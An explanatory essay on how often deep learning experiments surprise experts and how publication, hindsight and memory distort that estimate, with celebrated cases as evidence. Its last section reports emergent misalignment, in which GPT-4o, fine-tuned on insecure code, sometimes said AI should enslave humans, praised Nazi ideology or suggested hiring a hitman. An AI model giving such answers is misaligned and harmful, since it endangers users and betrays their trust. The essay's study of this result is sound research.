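# How often deep learning results surprise experts, and how selection distorts the estimate

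## What counts as a surprise, and why its frequency matters

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains large neural networks on data. Its researchers find out what works mostly by experiment, because they can seldom tell from theory whether a new training method will help. Several of the field's best-known results contradicted experts' expectations, and people often cite them as proof that nobody can predict such experiments. Whether they are right depends on how often experiments, including the dull ones, surprise the people who run them. This frequency is called the base rate of surprise, and it is the share of all cases in a named population whose result differed from a stated prediction by more than a stated margin.

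The rate of surprise matters in practice because researchers can skip experiments whose results they can predict. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for training runs. Suppose a project takes two days of thinking and coding and eight days of training, one run after another. Thinking a hundred times faster shortens it from ten days to just over eight. If the researcher can also predict half of the training well enough to skip it, the project takes about four days. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of skill at choosing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome does not need to run it, and can save the computing time for experiments with uncertain outcomes. Some software already works this way. In *MLE-World* (2026), a language model predicts what a machine learning program would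 print and whether it would crash, and the model's confidence in the most likely outcome determines whether the program has to run.

Waiting would matter most in a takeoff, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes much faster than before. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems that fully automate the research could plausibly cause one by improving AI software faster and faster, even on a fixed stock of chips. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times faster. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Buying more chips would only partly help, because some computations in a training run must wait for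 earlier ones. As Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extra chips therefore allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them.

### The experiment and its noise

A typical deep learning experiment changes an existing program, trains a model with the change in place, and compares the new score with the old one. In a small example from *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), the starting program was a simple text classifier with a log loss of 0.432 (a measure of error, so lower is better). An AI model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two sets of predictions. After training, the loss was 0.361.

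Experiments on language models cost much more. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put one training run of a fairly small model, with 486 million adjustable parameters, at about 45 hours on a current high-end chip. They needed feedback on 25,600 proposed changes, which would have cost over $16 million with real runs. They define the gain from a change as the reference program's loss minus the new loss, so a positive number is an improvement. Many gains are negative. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol proposed changes to one group of language models without seeing past results, 52.5 percent of the proposals made the loss worse. A failed experiment is therefore not a surprise by itself, since someone who expected about half the proposals to fail would have been roughly right.

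Scores also change when the same experiment is repeated. Training starts from random numbers, takes the data in random order and often distorts the training images at random, and a number called the seed fixes all these choices. The run-to-run spread is how much the score varies when only the seed changes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. With a sixteenth of the training, the standard deviation was 0.56 points and the gap was 6.6 points. Most of the spread after long training came from the limited number of test images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the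 other half, so their lead on the first half was almost all luck.

Image classifiers vary relatively little between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model with new seeds and found a spread about twice the sampling error usually quoted for a 1,000-question test. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, can vary far more. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that the rate at which a software agent made one particular click ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 over five seeds of the same training. With a spread that large, the sign of a single-run improvement of the size usually reported in the area is close to random. Other differences are clear despite the noise. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two text collections, and the worst run on one collection beat the best run on the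 other.

Any definition of surprise needs a margin wider than the run-to-run spread, or the count will include many results due only to lucky or unlucky seeds. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured the spread in their first experiment and afterwards ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. The spread also limits how accurate any forecaster can be. Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 experiments nine times each and calculated that a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still make about a third of the error made by someone who guesses that the next score will equal the last.

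### Four definitions of surprise

The loosest definition counts a result as a surprise whenever the researcher expected an improvement and got a loss, or the reverse. This definition is easy to apply, but noise can easily distort the count. The best of the five AI models that Bansal and colleagues tested predicted the right direction for 82 percent of proposed changes, so the other 18 percent count as surprises. But many of the changes barely moved the score, and the direction of such small effects may depend on how the data happened to be split. Every model's accuracy was higher when changes with small effects were left out.

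An interval surprise is a result that falls outside a range the forecaster stated beforehand. The forecaster must also have stated the probability that the result would fall inside that range. Under this definition, the forecaster has to commit to a margin.

Surprise can also be measured by the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened. The log score is −log p, which is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome given a 50% chance scores 1 bit, and one given a 1% chance scores about 6.6 bits. Since surprise on this measure is a matter of degree, counting surprises requires choosing a cut-off.

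A decision-changing surprise is a result that makes a researcher choose differently than they would have without it. The margin depends on the choice being made, and a forecasting error of any size counts only if it puts the result past the point where that choice changes.

The same result can count as a surprise under some of these definitions and not others. Suppose a researcher forecasts that a change will raise accuracy by 0.5 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.5 to 1.5, and will adopt the change if the gain is positive. The log score here assumes a bell-shaped forecast, with possible gains divided into steps of 0.2 points.

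| Measured gain | Direction | 90% interval | Log score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | as forecast | outside | 6.2 bits | adopt, as planned |
| −0.1 | wrong | inside | 3.6 bits | reject, plan reversed |

The gain of 1.8 is the bigger forecasting error by any numerical measure, but the researcher could have skipped the run and done the same thing. The gain of −0.1 is an unremarkable miss. (Even a result exactly on the forecast would score 2.9 bits with steps of this size.) However, it makes the run worthwhile because it changes what the researcher does. It was not especially unlikely either, since the chance of a negative gain under this forecast is about one in five, twice the chance of landing outside the interval.

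Changing the decision rule changes which result reverses the researcher's plan. Suppose the change makes the program so much slower that only a gain above 1 point would justify it. The researcher now plans to reject it, so a result of 1.8 reverses the plan and −0.1 confirms it. Noise can also keep a result of −0.1 from reversing the plan under the original rule. If the difference between two runs of identical code has a standard deviation above roughly 0.3 points, a researcher who weighs the forecast together with the measurement should still estimate a slightly positive gain and keep the change.

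### Why a bare surprise rate means little

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In any field, a calibrated forecaster's 90 percent intervals miss 10 percent of the time. An engineer predicting how far a steel beam will bend and a researcher predicting the effect of an untried training method will both be surprised one time in ten if both are calibrated. The engineer's interval may be a millimetre wide, while the researcher's may range from a large loss in performance to a large gain. Calibrated forecasters in a less predictable field therefore give wider intervals but are surprised just as often.

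Anyone can have a low surprise rate by making vague predictions. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench* that a forecaster who always answers "between minus infinity and infinity" achieves perfect coverage, meaning that every result lands inside the interval. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) predicted gaps in how models learn. Its intervals contained 98 of 100 outcomes, but they were so wide compared with the gaps that they gave almost no information about whether a gap was near zero.

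Statisticians handle this with the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses. For a 90 percent interval, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the result fell outside. In the example above, the penalty is 2 for the result of −0.1, from the width alone, and 2 + 20 × 0.3 = 8 for the result of 1.8. A forecaster who always offered −5 to 6 would not be surprised by either result, but would receive a penalty of 11 each time.

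A surprise rate is informative when it differs from the rate the forecaster's intervals imply. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, had a language model forecast the results of real experiments on 24 prediction tasks with tabular data, using 80 percent intervals. Only 46 to 54 percent of results landed inside the intervals, so about half were surprises when a fifth should have been. The excess measures overconfidence. Widening the intervals by the right amount would remove it without making the experiments any easier to predict. Widening them in the wrong places does not help. When the model also received an explanation of why the tested change should work, its intervals grew by 21 percent but coverage did not improve.

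Whether an interval is too wide depends on what the forecast is for. An interval for a single run cannot justifiably be narrower than the run-to-run noise. Its width should also be judged against the point where the decision would change. If the researcher in the example had good grounds to narrow the interval to between 0.2 and 0.8, nearly all the probability would favor adopting the change, and there would be little reason to run the experiment, though that also depends on the price of the run and the consequences of a mistake.

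### Surprises per what, and to whom

The rate of surprise also depends on what counts as one prediction. Fortune (2026) described an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work unattended on training a small language model. It is the best-known case of autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if the score improves. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. A forecaster who predicted "no improvement" for every run would have been wrong just under 3 percent of the time. A forecaster who made a single prediction, that the whole project would find nothing, would have been wrong. Karpathy himself had to decide whether to try the 20 changes on a larger model, where together they sped up training by 11 percent.

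Counting surprises by project inflates the rate, because a project contains many runs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes researchers training models run after run until they can judge an idea. If each run has an independent 5 percent chance of a surprise, a project of 20 runs has a 64 percent chance of at least one. A researcher could truthfully report either rate. Counting by run also requires a rule about crashes. Bansal and colleagues left out 19 of their 288 ideas because the run failed or a forecasting model gave no usable answer. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a crash nobody foresaw is a surprise to the person who paid for the run.

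There are fewer decisions than training runs, and counting comparisons can overstate the number of decisions. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studies developers who train small models on rival text collections to choose one for a large model. It measures decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that the small models rank in the same order as the large ones. The paper's 25 collections make 300 pairs, but a developer with one large model to train makes only one choice among the 25, and ranking the two worst collections in the wrong order doesn't affect that choice. The share of wrongly ranked pairs is therefore different from the chance of picking the wrong collection.

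A definition of surprise must also specify whose expectation the result violates. The researcher who runs an experiment has usually seen pilot runs and earlier failures. A specialist on the same topic knows the literature but has not seen the pilots, and most of the field first hears of the result when the paper appears. By then the researcher may have watched the effect emerge for months, so the same result can surprise the field without surprising the researcher. When the goal is to decide which experiments to skip, the relevant expectation is that of whoever decides whether to start the run, given everything that person or system knows at that moment. The prediction test in *TasteVal* fits this definition, since the models see the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores before they forecast the next one.

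That expectation is hard to recover afterwards because researchers seldom write it down. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, observed that machine learning papers extremely rarely contain an explicit hypothesis formed before the experiment. Automated researchers may leave better records. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one AI model keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions of the results and the conditions under which it would stop a run early.

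## How selection changes the apparent frequency of surprise

Researchers seldom write down their predictions, so most people estimate how often experiments are surprising from the results they have read or heard about. Surprising results are overrepresented in that sample because they are more likely than dull ones to become papers and, once published, more likely to become famous. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect, and its size can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

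### The selection formula

Let s be the true base rate of surprise among all the experiments in some population, under a fixed definition and margin. Let a be the probability that an expected result enters the record. The selection ratio r is how many times likelier a surprising result is to enter it, so a surprising result enters with probability ra. Out of N experiments, the record will hold about Nsra surprising results and N(1 − s)a expected ones. Dividing the surprising results by the total cancels both N and a, which leaves:

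apparent rate = sr / (sr + 1 − s)

Because a cancels, it makes no difference whether the record holds most experiments or one in a thousand. Only the ratio matters.

Suppose researchers run 10,000 experiments and 2 percent of the results, or 200, are surprises. They publish 40 percent of the surprising results and 2 percent of the expected ones, so r, the ratio of the two publication rates, is 20. The published results then include 80 surprises and 196 expected results, so 29 percent are surprises. Now suppose one in ten published surprises becomes famous, against one in a hundred of the other published results. That leaves 8 famous surprises and about 2 famous expected results. Someone who knew only the famous results would estimate the surprise rate at 80 percent, forty times the true rate.

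The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the number of surprises per expected result, because each filter multiplies the odds by its own ratio. The true odds are 1 to 49, publication raises them to 20 to 49, and fame raises them to 200 to 49, so the two filters together act like a single filter with a ratio of 200. Multiplying the ratios only works if the second ratio describes results that have already passed the first filter. For example, journals may have rejected the mild surprises, and the startling ones that remain may be unusually likely to become famous.

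Surprises also differ in size, and large ones are presumably published more often than small ones. The formula still holds if r is the average chance of recording a surprise divided by the average chance of recording an expected result, but r then depends on the margin that defines a surprise. A wider margin leaves fewer, larger surprises, which usually means a higher r, so a ratio measured with one margin can't be reused with another without adjustment.

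### Working backwards from the record

Usually people know the apparent rate and want the true one. If q is the apparent rate, solving the formula for s gives:

true rate = q / (q + r(1 − q))

With an apparent rate of 80 percent, the answer depends almost entirely on the selection ratio.

| Selection ratio r | True rate if 80% of recorded results are surprises |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 80% |
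| 10 | 29% |
| 200 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

This single equation has two unknowns, the true rate and r. Any apparent rate between 0 and 100 percent is consistent with every true rate in that range, given a suitable value of r. Collecting more famous results doesn't help. A historian who found 800 surprises among 1,000 famous results would know q to within two or three percentage points but would have learned nothing about r. When the true rate is low, the estimate is almost inversely proportional to the assumed value of r. If the historian took r to be 100 when it was really 200, the estimate would be 3.8 percent instead of 2.

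A list of famous surprises, together with the number of experiments the field ran, sets a lower limit on the true rate. In the example, 8 famous surprises in 10,000 experiments show that the rate is at least 0.08 percent. Comparisons over time can also work without r. If the odds of surprise in the journals doubled over a decade while editors and authors selected papers in the same way, the true odds doubled too. However, constant selection is a strong assumption for a field that has grown as fast as deep learning.

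### Surprises that never enter the record

The selection ratio can also be below 1, which makes surprises look rarer than they are. This seems most likely to happen in the laboratory, before anyone writes a paper. A researcher who expects an improvement and gets a worse result can easily blame a bug in the code. A run with a bug is no evidence about the idea, but if there is no bug and the researcher drops the idea anyway, a real surprise goes unreported.

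The best evidence on this habit comes from biology. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed what scientists in three molecular biology laboratories at an American university said at 12 of their weekly meetings. The scientists discussed 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of the results, or 53 percent, contradicted their predictions. For 196 of those 223, they first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature. They followed up 154 of them, and the unexpected finding appeared again in 84 cases. They then explained 51 of the 84 by theory and still blamed the method for the other 33.

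The surprise rate in these laboratories depends heavily on when one counts. At first sight, 53 percent of results were unexpected, but only 20 percent were unexpected and recurred, and 12 percent also received a theoretical explanation. The scientists did not follow up 69 unexpected results, so nobody knows whether those would have recurred. If all of them had, the 20 percent figure would be 37 percent. The scientists' initial suspicion of unexpected findings was reasonable, because 70 of the 154 they followed up failed to recur. In interviews, they explained their caution by how common errors of method are. The 53 percent may be too high as a rate for all experiments, since people tend to bring puzzling results to a meeting. It also rests on a simple division into consistent and inconsistent results, without a numerical margin.

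Fugelsang and colleagues reproduced the pattern with 32 volunteers, who judged whether a red pill caused happiness. Some descriptions gave a plausible biological mechanism and others an implausible one. Stronger data raised the volunteers' ratings by 2.03 points on a five-point scale when the mechanism was plausible, but by only 1.27 points when it was not. This difference was clear after 10, 20 and 30 observations but no longer statistically significant after 40. The volunteers came to accept unexpected data only after seeing it repeatedly. In deep learning, where one run can take days, a researcher may well abandon an idea after seeing an anomaly once.

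Publication can remove surprises too. Studies of several fields have found that reviewers and authors tend to favor positive results, which are often what the researcher predicted. Suppose researchers try 1,000 ideas and expect every one to work, but 600 fail. If every failure counts as a surprise, the true rate of surprise is 60 percent. If the researchers publish half of the successes and a twentieth of the failures, the journals will contain 200 successes and 30 failures, and the apparent rate will be 13 percent. The selection ratio here is 0.1. A researcher who expected most ideas to fail would be surprised by the successes instead, and the same publishing habits would exaggerate the rate.

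*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) argues that deep learning shares this aversion to negative results and that fierce competition makes it worse. Authors leave out failures partly because they think a failure will devalue the rest of the paper. Other people then spend time implementing methods that someone has already found to be inferior, and those who expected a method to work are surprised by the same failure. Unreported failures therefore raise the true rate of surprise while lowering the apparent rate.

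A surprise can also stay in the record under the wrong label. Gencoglu and colleagues describe a common way of working in which students alter a network by trial and error until the score improves and then come up with an explanation. The usual name for presenting such an explanation as if it had come first is HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known. The result is in the paper, but readers take it for a successful prediction. If authors relabel a share h of the recorded surprises in this way, the apparent rate becomes:

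sr(1 − h) / (sr + 1 − s)

If the true rate is 2 percent, the selection ratio is 20 and half of the surprises are relabelled, the apparent rate is 14.5 percent, compared with 29 percent without relabelling. When a fraction h of surprises is relabelled, the apparent rate cannot exceed 1 − h, however strongly journals select for surprises.

Authors also have a reason to relabel results in the other direction, from expected to surprising. *Advancing science by designing for surprise* describes two hypothetical students whose dissertations report identical experiments and findings. One writes for the subfield whose intuitions inspired the work, and the other writes for an equally relevant audience that holds different assumptions and will be surprised. The essay recommends the second approach because more people learn something from it. That may be good advice, but following it means that some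 results are recorded as surprising even though they didn't surprise the experimenters.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975) by giving students 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. A "before" group read only the description and gave each outcome a probability. Four "after" groups read the same text plus a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each group was told a different outcome, so three of the four received a false report.

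In one run of the Gurkha experiment, the students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. In all 24 such comparisons across the events, people who were told an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with an average of 10.8. By Fischhoff's calculation, hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the increase was proportionally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

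Doubling the odds of a rare outcome lowers its log score by about one bit. If hindsight doubles the odds, a result that deserved a 10 percent chance beforehand seems to have deserved 18 percent, and its score falls from 3.3 bits to 2.5. A list of surprises with a 15 percent cut-off would then leave it out. A result that deserved 1 percent would rise only to about 2 percent and stay on the list. Hindsight of this strength would therefore mostly remove borderline surprises.

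Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to read an outcome and answer as they would have without knowing it, and their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points too high on average. In another experiment, with 94 students, those who knew an outcome guessed what uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Researchers who look back at an old result are in much the same position, so they are likely to overestimate how well its discoverers could have predicted it and how well they would have predicted it themselves.

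People also misremember predictions they actually made. For *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. The students estimated the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao on the China trip. After each trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. The bias was weak for events they believed had not happened.

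The students later believed that 10 percent of the events they had originally given a probability of zero had happened, as had 16 percent of those they had given 5 percent. In their remembered predictions, hardly any event with a probability below 30 percent had happened. A survey that asked these students how often the trips had surprised them would therefore have found almost no big surprises, even though their original questionnaires recorded many.

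Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The wider literature is more favorable. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that the bias has been found in a wide variety of experiments and real-world settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. In the study closest to research, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found hindsight bias in judgments about the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's entry for it, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists one attempt to repeat it, which succeeded with 608 participants and a smaller effect of 0.40.

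Very large surprises may be an exception to hindsight bias. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, reported that after an unexpected event, people sometimes recall having predicted something quite different. Mark and Mellor, in *We don't expect it happened*, objected that these experiments had measured ratings of a product's quality and did not show a reversal of hindsight bias. Ofir and Mazursky, in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?*, later argued that a strong feeling of surprise alerts people to the gap between the outcome and what they knew before. If they are right, people forget small and moderate surprises but remember very large ones. A field's history would then seem to consist of a few large surprises and much predictable work, even if researchers had been mildly wrong most of the time.

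### What comes to mind

Even people who remember each result correctly can misjudge how common surprises are, because they estimate the number instead of counting. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people estimate how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. They played students recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Students asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 students judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

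The students recalled 65 percent of the famous names and 42 percent of the others, so the selection ratio r for memory was about 1.5. The famous names made up 49 percent of the list and 59 percent of what the students recalled. When two groups are almost equal in size, a small ratio like this is enough to reverse most people's judgment about which is larger. The same ratio matters much less for rare events, where it would make a true surprise rate of 2 percent look like 3 percent.

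Tversky and Kahneman found a larger error in another experiment, which asked 152 people whether certain letters, including K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five letters in the test are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K are easier to think of. The typical estimate was that K comes first twice as often as third, but it actually comes third twice as often as first, so the estimated odds were four times too high. The same error in the odds would make a surprise rate of 2 percent look like 7.5 percent. In a variant of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

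People seem to judge their own memories well, but what they remember is a poor sample of the world. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many flowers or Russian novelists they could name in two minutes, the estimates for different categories correlated at 0.93 with the numbers actually named in other attempts. None of these experiments measured what researchers remember over a career. Researchers hear the famous stories many times in lectures and conversations, so the ratio could be much higher for them.

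### Survivorship

Surprising methods that later fail are usually forgotten, while those that last enter the textbooks. Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney's similar complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and pushing the others into the background.

Survivorship affects the surprise rate in two steps, which work in opposite directions. Suppose a field publishes 100 surprising methods and 1,000 unsurprising ones, and later checks confirm 30 percent of the surprising methods and 90 percent of the rest. The survivors are 30 surprising methods and 900 others, so the share of surprises falls from 9 percent to 3. Then textbook writers choose what to include. If they take a third of the surviving surprises and one in a hundred of the other survivors, the textbooks will contain 10 surprising methods and 9 others, so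 more than half will be surprising, and all of the surprising ones will work. A student could easily conclude that surprising methods usually hold up, even though 70 percent of them failed the checks.

Later checks weakened one claim about automated network design. Researchers built programs, some of them very elaborate, that chose the structure of a neural network automatically, and they reported designs that beat hand-made ones. Gencoglu and colleagues cite later work in which the search strategies of leading programs did no better than random choice. That finding must have surprised many people who had relied on the programs. A history that covered only the methods still in use would omit both the finding and the original excitement.

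Methods that last can also stop seeming surprising. Students who learn a method as standard practice have no reason to think anyone ever doubted it, and hindsight makes the doubts hard to imagine even for people who were there.

### Measuring the net effect

Some filters favor surprises and others remove them, so the direction of the total bias depends on their relative strengths, which have to be measured for each record. Suppose researchers dismiss half of all surprises as bugs and write up the rest only 40 percent as often as expected results. These ratios multiply to 0.2, so a true rate of 2 percent becomes 0.4 percent among manuscripts. If journals then favor surprises by 20 to 1, the combined ratio is 4 and the published rate is 7.5 percent. A further fame filter of 10 to 1 raises it to 45 percent. If journals favored surprises by only 3 to 1, however, the combined ratio at publication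 would be 0.6, and the published rate would be lower than the true rate.

The most useful data would be a full list of the runs that a group of researchers started, with a prediction for each written down beforehand. The list would have to include crashes, abandoned runs and quick trials that nobody intends to report. Each prediction would need a range and a probability, and ideally a note of what the researcher planned to do next, so that readers could also count the surprises that changed a decision. Writing down predictions beforehand would remove hindsight and HARKing, and listing every run would remove selection among the runs. Experiments that nobody ran would still be missing. If the researchers also noted which runs they later published, they could calculate r for publication directly.

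Small gaps in the list of runs can change the estimate a lot. If the list covers 90 percent of the runs and 2 percent of those were surprises, the true rate could be from 1.8 to 11.8 percent, depending on how many of the missing runs were surprises. Crashed and abandoned runs are the most likely to be missing, and they are probably more surprising than average.

Gencoglu and colleagues propose a reform that would supply part of this. Authors would submit a hypothesis and an experimental design, and reviewers would accept or reject the plan before any experiments were run. The authors would then run the experiments and publish whatever they found. For those papers, the result could not influence acceptance, and the prediction would be recorded in advance. The scheme would still not capture the exploratory runs that led to the plan, and Gencoglu and colleagues concede that there are too few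 good reviewers to apply it everywhere.

A group that can't ask for a prediction before every run could ask before a random sample of runs. If 400 randomly chosen runs produced 8 surprises, the group's true rate would probably lie between 1 and 4 percent.

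## Evidence from celebrated results

Double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis are the results most often cited as proof that deep learning is unpredictable. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, found that the three original papers had 7,272 citations by June 2025. They also counted 389 papers at the three major machine learning conferences of 2024 that mentioned at least one of the three results by name. Anyone who follows the field will therefore encounter these results repeatedly, and could easily overestimate how many surprises there have been.

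### Three famous surprises

Statisticians had long taught that as a model gains adjustable parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises, because a large enough model can memorize its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that if the number of parameters keeps growing, the error can fall a second time, an effect called double descent. The statisticians' expectation had been in print for decades, but only as a general curve, without a margin or a forecast for any particular network. Other researchers had noticed double descent earlier, so it surprised most of the field but not all of it.

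In 2022, Power and colleagues described a delay in learning called grokking. A small network trained on a simple rule-based task soon gets every training example right but still does badly on examples it hasn't seen. Much later in training, its accuracy on unseen examples rises sharply. Researchers had expected accuracy on training and unseen examples to improve together, and they commonly stopped training once accuracy on unseen examples stopped improving. That practice is evidence of what they expected, but it isn't a recorded prediction.

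Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed in 2019, is that any large network with random starting values contains a much smaller one that could match its accuracy if trained alone for no longer than the large one. To find the smaller network, they trained the large one, deleted many of its connections, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. Engineers already knew they could delete many connections after training, but they had generally found the resulting small networks hard to train from scratch. The word "hypothesis" suggests a prediction, but we can't tell from it whether the idea came before the result.

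It is not clear that the people who ran the first experiments in any of the three cases had written down a forecast. The results contradicted widely held beliefs, so calling them surprises is reasonable. But nobody can calculate how far they fell outside a stated range, or what probability an expert would have given them beforehand.

### Whether the famous surprises turn up in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that all three phenomena seldom appear when people train models for real use. Double descent is not expected when training includes suitable regularization (measures that discourage memorizing), as practical training nearly always does. This may be why it generally doesn't show up in studies of how language models improve with size. Grokking mostly occurs with small artificial datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed,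 and researchers who produced it with other kinds of data did so by greatly increasing the network's starting values. Grokking also looks more dramatic when measured by accuracy, which jumps suddenly, than when measured by loss.

Lottery tickets seem to exist, but the known way to find one begins with training the full network, which the small network was supposed to make unnecessary. Despite much effort, nobody has found a practical way to identify them before training. Frankle himself later said he no longer thought people should do research on them.

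If this is right, an engineer could train commercial models for years without encountering any of the three, and the famous surprises would be a poor guide to the experiments most researchers run. But the argument does not extend to surprises in general, because Jeffares and van der Schaar deliberately chose three phenomena that challenge intuition and do not appear prominently in applications. Someone who collected surprises from commercial training would have a different list.

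The best reply is that a rare phenomenon can still show that a general theory is wrong. The old curve implied that beyond a certain size, a bigger model does worse on new data. Anyone choosing the size of a network could apply that rule, so a clear counterexample matters even to people who never see a second descent in their own results. The counterexample also led theorists to reconsider whether memorizing the training data is harmful at all. Work on grokking led one group to notice a numerical instability in a standard component of neural networks and to develop a more stable version.

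Jeffares and van der Schaar largely agree with this reply. They want researchers to use such phenomena to test broad theories, and object mainly to treating each one as a separate puzzle. But the reply is about how much a surprise can teach, not how often surprises happen. If anything, once a surprise has corrected a theory, people who use the new theory should be surprised less often.

### Emergent misalignment and the survey before its release

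There is better evidence of what people expected for a more recent surprise. In work first released in February 2025, researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security hole. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the model was expected to learn only this narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the same expectation as the normal one for this kind of training.

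The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests. But its answers to ordinary questions also changed. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, or suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, or in conflict with human values, while none of the original model's answers were. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained the same code but the user had asked for it to be insecure, for instance for a class. It was almost absent in weaker models, while in the newer GPT-4.1 the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50 percent. A pilot experiment on a weak model would therefore have given little warning.

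Before releasing the result, the team surveyed other researchers' expectations by asking them to rate a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones. Owain Evans, who leads the group, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey" and that respondents did not know about the surprising finding. He said they had not expected it, and he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the team also writes that, as far as it knows, nobody had predicted this type of behavior. The supplement contains no figures from the survey, and the team does not appear to have published the number of respondents, how it chose them or what ratings they gave.

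Because the ratings are missing, nobody can tell from the survey whether the respondents thought the result somewhat unlikely or almost impossible, or how much they disagreed with each other. People might call a result surprising if they had given it a 5 percent chance (a log score of 4.3 bits) or a 0.1 percent chance (10 bits).

Survey respondents who don't know which results are real can't adjust their memories to fit the outcome, so hindsight bias should be small. Their answers still depend on what else is on the list, because a strange result stands out more among dull alternatives than among equally strange ones. Respondents may also suspect that the team ran the survey because something odd had happened, which could make them rate the odd results as more likely than they otherwise would.

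Even a large survey with published ratings could not have given a base rate, because the striking result prompted the survey. If teams run such surveys only after a surprise, expected results cannot enter the record, and the selection ratio has no upper limit. The surveys would then find surprise whether the true rate was 50 percent or 0.01 percent.

The survey is still useful as a check on later opinions. *Nature* published the referees' reports on the article in a *Peer Review File*. One referee called the jump from insecure code to hostility toward humans very surprising. Another at first called the finding unexpected, but wrote in the next round that earlier research could readily explain it. That research had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses requests, so the referee thought it unsurprising that narrow training could switch refusal off everywhere.

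Betley and colleagues replied that refusal is a separate matter. Their model still mostly refused harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to harmless ones. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become broadly misaligned. This answers the specific objection well, though it doesn't show that no expert could have predicted the result. But by the time of the second report, the finding was months old and several other groups had built on it, so any judgment made then about how predictable it had been was open to hindsight bias.

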